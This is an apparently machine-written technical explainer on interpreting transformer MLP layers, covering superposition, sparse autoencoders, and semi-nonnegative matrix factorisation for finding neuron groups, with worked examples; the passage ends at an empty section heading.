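# Matrix Factorisation and Compositional Neuron Groups in Transformer MLP Layers

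## What does an MLP layer do, and why study its neurons in groups?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most current ones are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, also known as feed-forward layers, process each position separately. An MLP layer contains thousands of small units called neurons. Researchers can record the number each neuron outputs for each word, but interpreting these numbers is harder because many neurons respond to several things with no obvious connection.

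Matrix factorisation is one way to interpret an MLP layer. It approximates a large table of recorded activations as the product of two much smaller tables, which reveals groups of neurons that tend to be active together. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied a version of this method to the MLP layers of three language models. They argued that the resulting groups represent recognisable concepts, and that related concepts share some of their neurons.

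### The residual stream

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers; in the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, $d$ is 768. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at a token position is the residual stream. If $h$ is the residual stream as it enters one block of the transformer, then

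$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Only the attention term draws on the vectors at other positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, unrolls these equations over all the blocks to show that the final vector equals the initial one plus the sum of everything the layers have added. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Because the layers' contributions are added together, a researcher can isolate the contribution of one layer or one neuron. After the last block, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix $E$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

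### The MLP equations, plain and gated

In its original form an MLP layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_V\,\sigma(W_K h) = W_V a.$$

The first matrix, $W_K$, has $d_a$ rows, one per neuron. Row $k_i$ is the direction that neuron $i$ detects: the dot product $k_i \cdot h$ is large when the residual stream points that way. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each of these numbers separately. In the simplest case, ReLU, it replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the vector $a$ of activations, usually about four times as long as the residual stream; GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. The second matrix, $W_V$, has one column per neuron, and multiplying it by $a$ amounts to adding up the columns:

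$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_a} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot h).$$

Column $v_i$ is the neuron's output vector. It is fixed after training, and only the amount $a_i$ changes from token to token. The neuron can therefore move the residual stream along only one direction.

There is also a mathematical reason to treat neurons as units of analysis. Since $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, rotating the coordinates of $a$ would change what the layer computes. Barez and colleagues call a set of axes with this property a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis because nothing in the architecture singles out its individual coordinates.

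Many recent models use a gated version of the layer. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) names PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that have adopted its common form, SwiGLU. Each neuron now has two detecting directions, and so two dot products, a gate value $g_i$ and a linear value $u_i$:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot h, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot h.$$

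Here $\sigma$ is the Swish function, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which is close to $x$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. The gate controls whether the neuron contributes, and $u_i$ can then have either sign. For example, if $g_i = 3$, then $\sigma(g_i) \approx 2.86$, so the activation is about 5.7 when $u_i = 2$ and about −5.7 when $u_i = -2$. When the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector from the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that an activation can also be weakly negative because Swish dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs ($\sigma(-1) \approx -0.27$), which reverses the sign of $u_i$.

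Negative activations are as meaningful as positive ones. Flipping the signs of both $w^{\text{in}}_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so which sign counts as positive is an accident of training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it contributes the negative of its output vector. Any method for grouping neurons in current models has to handle both signs.

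### Neurons as memories that promote tokens

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but for some years researchers studied them far less than attention. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed treating each neuron as a memory entry. In this reading, the direction $k_i$ is a key that matches certain contexts, and the output vector $v_i$ is the value the layer retrieves when the key matches.

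They tested the keys on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, found the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of those passages. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while neurons in the higher layers responded more often to subject matter, such as television shows. But the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron stores one memory.

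For the values, they used vocabulary projection, which has since become a standard tool. It treats a vector as if it were the model's final vector, multiplies it by the output matrix $E$, and ranks the tokens by score, from those the vector promotes most to those it suppresses most. This assumes that the vector's layer uses the same coordinates as the last layer.

That assumption failed in the lowest ten layers of the Wikipedia model, where a neuron's top token almost never matched the word that followed its top passage. From layer 11 upwards the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%.

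Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what one neuron does to a prediction. Let $e_w$ be the row of $E$ for token $w$. Since the model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, adding $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream multiplies the unnormalised probability of $w$ by

$$\exp(a_i\, e_w \cdot v_i).$$

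The product $e_w \cdot v_i$ is the same in every context, and the activation scales it. If the product is 0.5, an activation of 4 makes the token about 7.4 times more likely relative to a token whose product is 0, and an activation of −4 makes it about 7.4 times less likely. One output vector in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Annotators could assign 37% of the top tokens of sampled GPT-2 output vectors to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%.

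The same exercise gave much worse results on the output of a whole layer. Excluding function words and punctuation, only 12% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 20% in the Wikipedia model belonged to a concept. The layer's output is therefore much harder to interpret than the individual neuron contributions that add up to it. But those contributions don't explain the output individually. In the 2020 experiments, a typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from that of every neuron in it. The prediction in these cases came from a combination of neurons, which is one reason to study them in groups.

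### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The second reason is that a single neuron's activation is often ambiguous. When Anthropic announced its paper *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, it described a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affects the model's behaviour for more than one of these concepts, since a neuron might fire on Korean text without anything later in the model depending on it.

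The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the text that the model tracks. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the idea with five features in a plane whose two axes stand for neurons. The feature directions form a regular pentagon. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so the five features interfere. When one feature is present at strength 1, a measurement along a neighbouring direction gives $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$ instead of 0. If the features rarely occur together, the network can tolerate these errors and represent three more features than it has neurons. Each neuron then responds to several features, so the neurons appear polysemantic when studied individually.

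*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews theoretical models in which a layer's width must be nearly quadratic in the number of nonzero features for a single linear map to recover every combination of them. Sparse optimisation, which looks for the fewest features that account for the activations, can recover them from a layer whose width is only linear in that number. This result favours methods that look for sparse combinations.

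If superposition is real, it is better to study directions, each a weighted mixture of many coordinates, than individual neurons. Much of the field moved from neurons to directions for this reason, although the evidence for superposition was always indirect. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity, which people do observe, is a different concept from superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for every feature. The superposition hypothesis has been openly disputed since October 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames the classic cases on ordinary and mostly fixable faults, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons.

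### Tools for finding and testing directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer, mostly zero vector $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ as $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions. Training minimises $\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where $\lambda$ controls how strongly training penalises the use of more directions.

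A transcoder has the same sparse middle layer, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. This makes it a wide, sparse substitute for the MLP layer.

Steering means adding a direction $f$ to a model's activations while it runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha f$, to push its output towards a concept. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe an MLP neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Overlapping directions make steering less precise. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a direction estimated from a limited set of examples may also pick up other things that happen to occur in them.

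Ablation removes a component's contribution to the model's computation. The experimenter replaces the component's activation with a reference value, such as zero or its average, runs the rest of the computation, and measures what the model can no longer do.

### Neuron, group or direction

Researchers can analyse an MLP layer in terms of single neurons, groups of neurons or learned directions. Within the layer, each of these units is a list $z$ of $d_a$ weights, one for each neuron. A single neuron has one nonzero weight, a group has a few, and an arbitrary direction has no restriction on its weights. The unit adds $f = W_V z$ to the residual stream. Because the layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, many different lists $z$ produce the same $f$, so a direction that an SAE finds in the residual stream does not identify which neurons produced it.

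A single neuron is a real part of the model, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that it is readable enough by itself. A group of neurons is also made of the model's own parts, and it can be more specific than any of its members. Suppose neuron 1 fires on recipes and court rulings, neuron 2 on recipes and football reports, and neuron 3 on recipes and Korean text, each with an activation of 1. Of these kinds of text, only recipes activate all three neurons.

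| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Court ruling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Football report | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Korean text | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

No single column separates recipes from everything else, but the average does. A court ruling in Korean averages 0.67, so the cut-off must be higher. A Korean court ruling about a football match would score as high as a recipe, but few such texts exist.

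The output side works in a similar way. Suppose each neuron's output vector is the sum of two unit vectors, one for recipe words and one for the neuron's other topic, and all the topics are at right angles. One neuron's output then has a cosine of 0.71 with the recipe direction. The sum of all three outputs has a recipe part of length 3 and three other parts of length 1, so its cosine rises to 0.87. For $n$ such neurons, the cosine is $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$.

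The activations of real neurons vary in strength and sign, so a useful group needs a weight for each member. Later layers don't necessarily use neurons together just because they fire together, and showing that they do requires steering or ablation. A single MLP layer of GPT-2 small contains about 4.8 billion different sets of three neurons, too many to inspect, so the search for groups has to start from patterns in recorded activations.

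## What is nonnegative matrix factorisation, and what did it find in neural networks before 2025?

Suppose a researcher runs a text of $n$ tokens through a model and records the activations of one MLP layer. The results form a matrix $A$ with a row for each of the $d_a$ neurons and a column for each token. Factorisation approximates this matrix by the product of two smaller ones:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Z \in \mathbb{R}^{d_a \times k}, \quad Y \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times n}.$$

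Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a feature, meaning a list of weights over the neurons. The coefficient $Y_{ij}$ is the amount of feature $i$ on token $j$, so the activations on that token are approximately a weighted sum of features, $a_j \approx \sum_i Y_{ij} z_i$. Since $k$ is much smaller than $n$, there are too few features for each token to have its own, and the features have to capture patterns that recur across tokens. For 10,000 tokens in GPT-2 small, $A$ has 30.7 million entries, while $Z$ and $Y$ together have 1.3 million if $k = 100$.

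### One problem under four sets of constraints

*Deep Matrix Factorizations* (De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert, 2020) notes that factorisation methods differ mostly in how they measure error and which constraints they add. Four common methods all minimise the sum of squared differences between the entries of $A$ and $ZY$, written $\lVert A - ZY \rVert_F^2$.

| Method | Constraint on $Z$ | Constraint on $Y$ | What a feature is |
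|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Columns have length 1 and are at right angles | None | A direction along which the data vary a lot |
| k-means clustering | None | Each column has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | The average of a cluster of tokens |
| Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative entries | No negative entries | A part that can only be added |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) | None | No negative entries | A pattern of positive and negative weights that can only be added |

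PCA usually starts by subtracting each neuron's average activation. It then achieves the lowest possible error for a given $k$, because any product $ZY$ can be rewritten with the columns of $Z$ at right angles to each other. The other methods accept a larger error for features that may be easier to interpret. NMF also needs data without negative entries, because the product of two nonnegative matrices has no negative entries.

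### Why forbidding subtraction produces parts

A well-known 1999 experiment compared PCA, NMF and a form of k-means on 2,429 photographs of faces. Each photograph was a column of 361 pixel values, and each method produced 49 features, which can also be viewed as pictures. The k-means features were whole faces, because k-means represents each photograph with a single feature. The PCA features also covered the whole face, and some looked distorted, because PCA can combine features and cancel the unwanted parts with negative coefficients. The NMF features were parts of faces, such as mouths and noses.

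Suppose the factorisation is exact and neuron $m$ has zero activation on token $j$. Under NMF, that activation is a sum over features $i$ of the products $Z_{mi}Y_{ij}$. None of these can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every product is zero. Every feature present on the token must therefore give the neuron a weight of zero. A feature that combined the neurons for recipes with those for court rulings could not be present on a token that activated only the recipe neurons, because no other feature could cancel the activation it would add to the court-ruling neurons. NMF therefore tends to split such a feature in two.

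In the same work, NMF also separated the meanings of ambiguous words. The data matrix contained word counts from encyclopedia articles, with a row for each word and a column for each article. "Lead" had a large weight in one feature with "metal", "copper" and "steel", and in another with "person", "rules" and "law". An ambiguous word resembles a polysemantic neuron because its count is ambiguous by itself but can be interpreted using the other words that occur with it.

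The 1999 researchers did not expect nonnegativity to reveal parts in every dataset. They thought it would probably fail on pictures of objects seen from very different angles, for example. Barez and colleagues add that NMF doesn't explicitly encourage sparse features. Zeros in the factors are a side effect of the nonnegativity constraint, and their number depends on the data.

### SNMF as a softened k-means

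Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, extended the approach to data with both signs by dropping the constraint on $Z$ and keeping the one on $Y$. They started from k-means. Let $Y_{ij} = 1$ if token $j$ belongs to cluster $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $z_i$ be the average of cluster $i$. Each token belongs to exactly one cluster, so

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{i} Y_{ij}\,\lVert a_j - z_i \rVert^2 = \lVert A - ZY \rVert_F^2.$$

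The left side is the quantity that k-means minimises, and the right side is the factorisation error. SNMF allows the coefficients to be any nonnegative numbers instead of only 0 and 1. A token can then belong to several clusters to different degrees, as a token from a Korean court ruling should. The lowest achievable error can't be higher than with k-means, because every k-means solution is still allowed.

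They illustrated this with a matrix of five rows and seven columns that had both positive and negative entries. k-means put the first three columns in one cluster and the last four in the other. In the SNMF solution, each column's larger coefficient matched its k-means cluster, but the fourth column had coefficients of 0.77 and 1.03, so it drew on both features. The error was 0.27944, compared with 0.27940 for a factorisation without any sign constraints, so the constraint on $Y$ barely increased the error in this small case.

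But SNMF features need not resemble typical data, and in the example they were far from the k-means averages. To make the features easier to interpret, Ding and colleagues also proposed Convex-NMF, a stricter variant whose features are weighted averages of the data columns. On the same matrix, its features stayed close to the k-means averages, but its error was higher than SNMF's, at 0.309.

Dropping the constraint on $Z$ also weakens the argument that the factorisation finds parts. A weight of +1 in one feature can now cancel a weight of −1 in another, so an inactive neuron no longer rules out every feature that includes it. Shafran and colleagues say that SNMF keeps the interpretability of NMF, but they also set most of the weights in each feature to zero, which makes cancellation less likely.

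### When is a factorisation unique?

If two different pairs of matrices give the same $A$, the data can't show which features are the real ones. For any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $Q$,

$$ZY = (ZQ)(Q^{-1}Y).$$

Some choices of $Q$ only reorder the features or change their scale, which is harmless. Without constraints every other $Q$ is allowed too, and the features can be mixed at will. Nonnegativity excludes many of these mixtures but not always all of them. Take three neurons and two tokens:

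$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both products are exact and contain no negative numbers, but they describe the layer differently. In one, each token mixes two groups of two neurons, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). In the other, each token has its own feature, which involves all three neurons.

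Barez and colleagues mention that NMF can have a unique answer under separability, the assumption that each feature occurs almost alone in at least one example. The features must then be among the columns of $A$, so here they would be (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2). If the real features are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and no token in the sample contains just one of them, the assumption leads to the wrong answer. More varied text would help, since adding one token with activations (1, 1, 0) and another with (0, 1, 1) would leave those two features as the only solution, up to order and scale.

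The extra tokens don't settle the matter for SNMF. It can replace (0, 1, 1) by (−1, 0, 1) and write the token (0, 1, 1) as

$$(0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 0) + (-1, 0, 1).$$

Every token's coefficients remain nonnegative. The same trick works whenever there are two or more features, so SNMF needs further constraints to have a unique solution. A preference for sparse features doesn't decide this case, because (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) both have two nonzero weights. A preference for sparse coefficients would favour (0, 1, 1), because its token is then represented with one feature instead of two.

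NMF is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Programs usually improve $Z$ with $Y$ fixed, then $Y$ with $Z$ fixed, and repeat until the error stops falling. The result may be a local minimum, and different starting values can produce different features. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a particular neuron group.

### Factorising language models

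Before 2025, researchers had factorised MLP neurons and had tested the causal effects of factorised features, but not in the same work. Ecco, a software library for inspecting transformer language models, factorises neuron activations with its *NMF* function. The function stacks the activations of several MLP layers into one matrix, so a single feature can include neurons from different layers. In the documentation's example, it reduces the more than 18,000 neurons of distilgpt2, a smaller version of GPT-2, to 32 features. It then plots each feature's strength along the text. These plots can suggest what a feature responds to, but the function does no steering or ablation.

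Ecco replaces negative activations with zero before the factorisation. This loses little in GPT-2, because its activation function never goes below about −0.17. In a gated model it would remove much of the signal, including everything the "John" neuron in Llama contributes when its gate is open.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, studied the hidden states, the vectors that pass between layers, of BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google that reads the context on both sides of a word. They pooled the hidden states from all layers and learned a single set of features for them, with a penalty that kept most coefficients at zero. As in SNMF, the coefficients are nonnegative and the features can have either sign. The method typically uses more features than the hidden state has dimensions, so it relies on sparsity to constrain the factorisation,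 whereas the other methods rely on a small $k$.

Some features corresponded to word meanings. One responded to "left" in any sense at the input, but by layer 4 it was much stronger when "left" was a verb. A simple classifier using only this feature's coefficient identified the verb uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 96.5%, about the same as a BERT model trained for the task. Other features appeared later in the network. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "10 ft (3 m)". None of its 200 strongest examples in layer 6 fitted this pattern, compared with 95.5% in layer 10.

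Yun and colleagues tested some of their interpretations by editing the text. A feature for strings of adjectives had a coefficient of 9.5 on a phrase from a music review, 9.2 with similar adjectives substituted, 6.2 with neutral ones, and 0 on an unrelated sentence. These edits show what activates the feature, but not whether BERT's predictions depend on it, because nobody changed the feature inside the model.

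Researchers first applied SNMF to language models in work on image captioning. In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) recorded the residual stream near the last layer of a captioning model, built on the language model OPT-6.7B, whenever the model produced a chosen word. For "dog", they factorised the recorded vectors into 20 features. One feature corresponded to hot dogs, and others to black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, and dogs running or playing.

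Parekh and colleagues also compared three of the methods in the table above. Using vocabulary projection, they listed the words that each feature promoted and measured the average overlap between the lists. For "dog", the overlap was 50% with k-means, 9% with SNMF and 0.4% with PCA. PCA's words matched the images poorly, however, and they judged SNMF the best compromise. For "bus", a baseline that reused the largest recorded vectors as features produced words that fitted new images better than SNMF did. They aimed to describe the model's representations and did not test how the features affected its captions.

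### Causal tests on classifiers

The causal tests came from image recognition. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) studied ResNet50V2, which sorts photographs into categories, in *CRAFT*. They cut the images in a category into smaller crops, recorded one layer's activations, and applied NMF to them. They could use NMF because the network's ReLU functions never output negative numbers. The features for "chain saw" included the engine and the blade, but also human heads, vegetation and jeans.

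To find out which features mattered, they multiplied the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilt the activations from the altered coefficients, and ran the rest of the network. They scored each feature with its total Sobol index. If $M_i$ is the random multiplier for feature $i$, $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other multipliers, and $s$ is the network's output, then

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

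This is the share of the output's variation that remains, on average, when all the other features are held fixed. It includes effects that feature $i$ has only in combination with others. Removing features in order of this index lowered the network's score for the category faster than following an older ranking based on gradients. The test runs on the rebuilt activations, so it can't measure anything that the factorisation left out.

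In one of their examples, a network had labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The most influential features were dirt and ski trousers, both common in pictures of people shovelling. The explanations also helped people predict the network's decisions in two of three tasks. For huskies and wolves, participants who saw explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as those who didn't. In the third task, with two species of fox, they did slightly worse than those who saw none.

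*CRAFT* also introduced a recursive step for features that were hard to interpret. Fel and colleagues took the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for such a feature and factorised their activations in an earlier layer, where the network might not yet have merged the underlying concepts. Participants who were asked whether a crop better fitted the resulting sub-feature or the original feature chose the sub-feature about three-quarters of the time. An older method, deep semi-NMF, builds a hierarchy without a neural network by factorising the coefficient matrix again. De Handschutter and colleagues describe a case where successive levels captured the pose, expression and identity of faces.

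In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) extended the method to text by applying NMF to the last layer of transformers trained to classify the sentiment of reviews. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) divides the procedure into three steps: find the features with NMF, rank them by total Sobol index, and trace each one to the parts of the text that produced it. Jourdan and colleagues reported that the features agreed with human concepts better than those of earlier methods and passed tests of their influence on the classifier.

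These tests suit a classifier, which outputs a score for each of a fixed set of categories. A language model generates one token at a time from tens of thousands of options, and each token depends on the text before it, so a feature in a middle layer may affect the text only several words later. Testing such a feature requires steering the model and reading the text it generates.

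## How does semi-nonnegative factorisation extract neuron groups from an MLP layer?

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, looked for MLP layer features they could test in this way. They published the work at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026 as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. Their algorithm updates $Z$ and $Y$ in turn. Its main addition to Ding, Li and Jordan's general method is a step that sets nearly all the weights in each feature to zero.

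### Recording activations and choosing k

Shafran and colleagues trained on only 200 artificial sentences. They sampled 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, and factorised each MLP layer's activations separately. The MLP layers in Llama and Gemma are gated, so their activations can be positive or negative.

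The factorisation doesn't use the concept labels, but the choice of text still limits which groups it can find. For example, it can't find a group for Korean text from English sentences. And because the 20 concepts came from a catalogue of SAE features, the text is biased towards concepts that SAEs had already found.

The researcher must set $k$, the number of features, in advance. Shafran and colleagues tried 100, 200, 300 and 400. If their sentences averaged 20 tokens, $A$ had about 4,000 columns, so $k = 400$ allowed one feature for every ten tokens, or two per sentence. At that ratio, some features may describe a single sentence rather than a recurring pattern.

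Suslik, Shafran and Geva later used the same method to erase knowledge from models in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026). To choose $k$, they looked at features of Gemma's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, with $k$ set to 100, 200 and 300. They chose 100 because it gave coherent features without splitting the vocabulary too finely, and used 200 for Llama because its residual stream is about 1.8 times as wide as Gemma's.

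### Updating the features

With $Y$ held fixed, the best $Z$ has a closed formula:

$$Z \leftarrow A Y^\top (Y Y^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

This formula fits a separate linear regression for each neuron. Row $m$ of $Z$ contains the weights that best predict neuron $m$'s activations from the $k$ coefficients. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable when two features have nearly the same coefficients on every token. Suslik and colleagues set it to 0.0001. If $A = ZY$ exactly, $Y$ is correct, and $\lambda = 0$, the formula returns the correct $Z$ in one step, because $ZYY^\top(YY^\top)^{-1} = Z$.

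The regression gives almost every neuron some weight in every feature, so the algorithm applies a "winner-take-all" rule. It keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each column of $Z$ and sets the rest to zero. Shafran and colleagues kept 1% of the entries in Llama and Gemma, and 5% in GPT-2 Small because its layers are narrower.

| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Share kept | Neurons per group |
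|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1% | about 143 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | 1% | about 92 |
| GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 5% | about 154 |

These groups are small parts of a layer but still large for a person to inspect neuron by neuron. The percentages also determine how much the groups can overlap. With 100 features and 1% of neurons in each, the average neuron belongs to one group, so for every neuron in two groups there must be another in none. The factorisation reconstructs the activations of a neuron in no group as zero. With 400 features the average rises to four groups, and in GPT-2 Small, where each group contains 5% of neurons, the average is five with 100 features.

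A neuron dropped from a group can rejoin it, because the next iteration recomputes all of $Z$ from $A$ and $Y$.

### Updating the coefficients

The same kind of regression would give the best $Y$ for a fixed $Z$, but some of the coefficients would come out negative. The algorithm uses this rule instead:

$$Y \leftarrow Y \odot \sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top A]_+ + [Z^\top Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^\top A]_- + [Z^\top Z]_+\,Y}}.$$

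The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, and the division and square root are also entrywise. $[X]_+$ keeps the positive entries of $X$ and replaces the others with zero. $[X]_-$ does the same for the negative entries and drops their minus signs, so $X = [X]_+ - [X]_-$.

The fraction comes from the condition for a minimum. The derivative of the squared error with respect to $Y$ is $2(Z^\top Z Y - Z^\top A)$, which is zero when $Z^\top A = Z^\top Z Y$. Splitting both sides into positive and negative parts and moving every term with a minus sign across the equation gives

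$$[Z^\top A]_+ + [Z^\top Z]_-\,Y = [Z^\top A]_- + [Z^\top Z]_+\,Y.$$

These are the numerator and the denominator. When they are equal, the rule multiplies the coefficient by 1, so it doesn't change. When the numerator is larger, raising the coefficient would reduce the error, so the rule multiplies it by more than 1.

None of the four terms can be negative as long as $Y$ has no negative entries. The square root of the fraction is then nonnegative, so multiplying a nonnegative coefficient by it gives a nonnegative result. Ding, Li and Jordan proved that the rule never increases the error while $Z$ stays fixed. Their guarantee does not cover the whole algorithm here, because removing most of the weights from $Z$ can increase the error.

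The argument also depends on the starting values, which the paper describes in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the entries of $Z$ come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and those of $Y$ from a standard normal distribution. Appendix A reverses the two distributions. Only the appendix version keeps $Y$ nonnegative, because about half of all draws from a standard normal distribution are negative and the update can't make a negative coefficient positive. Negative entries in $Y$ may also make the number under the square root negative. Suslik and colleagues use the appendix version. They add that the starting coefficients must be strictly positive, since multiplying a coefficient of zero leaves it at zero.

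The product $ZY$ doesn't determine the scale of each feature, so each iteration also sets it by scaling the feature's coefficients to a total length of 1. The appendix says to divide the columns of $Y$ and adjust the matching columns of $Z$, but a column of $Y$ belongs to a token and has no matching column in $Z$. Suslik and colleagues rescale the rows of $Y$, which leaves the product unchanged when the matching columns of $Z$ are adjusted to compensate. The rescaling doesn't affect which neurons survive in a group, because it multiplies all of a feature's weights by the same number.

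### One update by hand

Take four neurons, two features and three tokens, and leave out the winner-take-all step. Let

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y_{\text{true}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = ZY_{\text{true}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 4 \\ 1 & 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first token contains only the first feature, the second token only the second feature, and the third token contains both. The aim is to recover $Y_{\text{true}}$ from $A$ and $Z$, starting with every coefficient equal to 1. The update needs two products:

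$$Z^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 1 & 13 \\ 1 & 5 & 7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^\top Z = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 1 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither contains a negative number, so the terms with a minus subscript vanish and the fraction is $Z^\top A$ divided by $Z^\top Z Y$. With $Y$ all ones, every entry in the first row of $Z^\top Z Y$ is $6 + 1 = 7$, and every entry in the second row is $1 + 5 = 6$. The new coefficients are

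$$Y = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{6/7} & \sqrt{1/7} & \sqrt{13/7} \\ \sqrt{1/6} & \sqrt{5/6} & \sqrt{7/6} \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.93 & 0.38 & 1.36 \\ 0.41 & 0.91 & 1.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared error falls from 17 to 4.0. A second update gives rows of about (0.93, 0.21, 1.61) and (0.24, 0.92, 1.10), with an error of 1.4.

The coefficients that should be zero converge slowly. As the first feature's coefficient on the second token shrinks, the fraction that multiplies it approaches 1, so each update reduces it by less. After 100 updates it is still about 0.0035. This is probably one reason the full algorithm can need thousands of iterations.

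Suppose a fourth token has activations (−2, −1, 0, 1), the negative of the first feature. Its entries in $Z^\top A$ are −6 and −1, so both numerators are zero and both coefficients drop to zero at the first update. SNMF can't represent this token by subtracting the first feature, so it needs another feature with the opposite signs. In a gated model, a neuron group that promotes one concept when its activations are positive and another when they are negative would therefore appear as two features.

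### Reading the tokens and the direction

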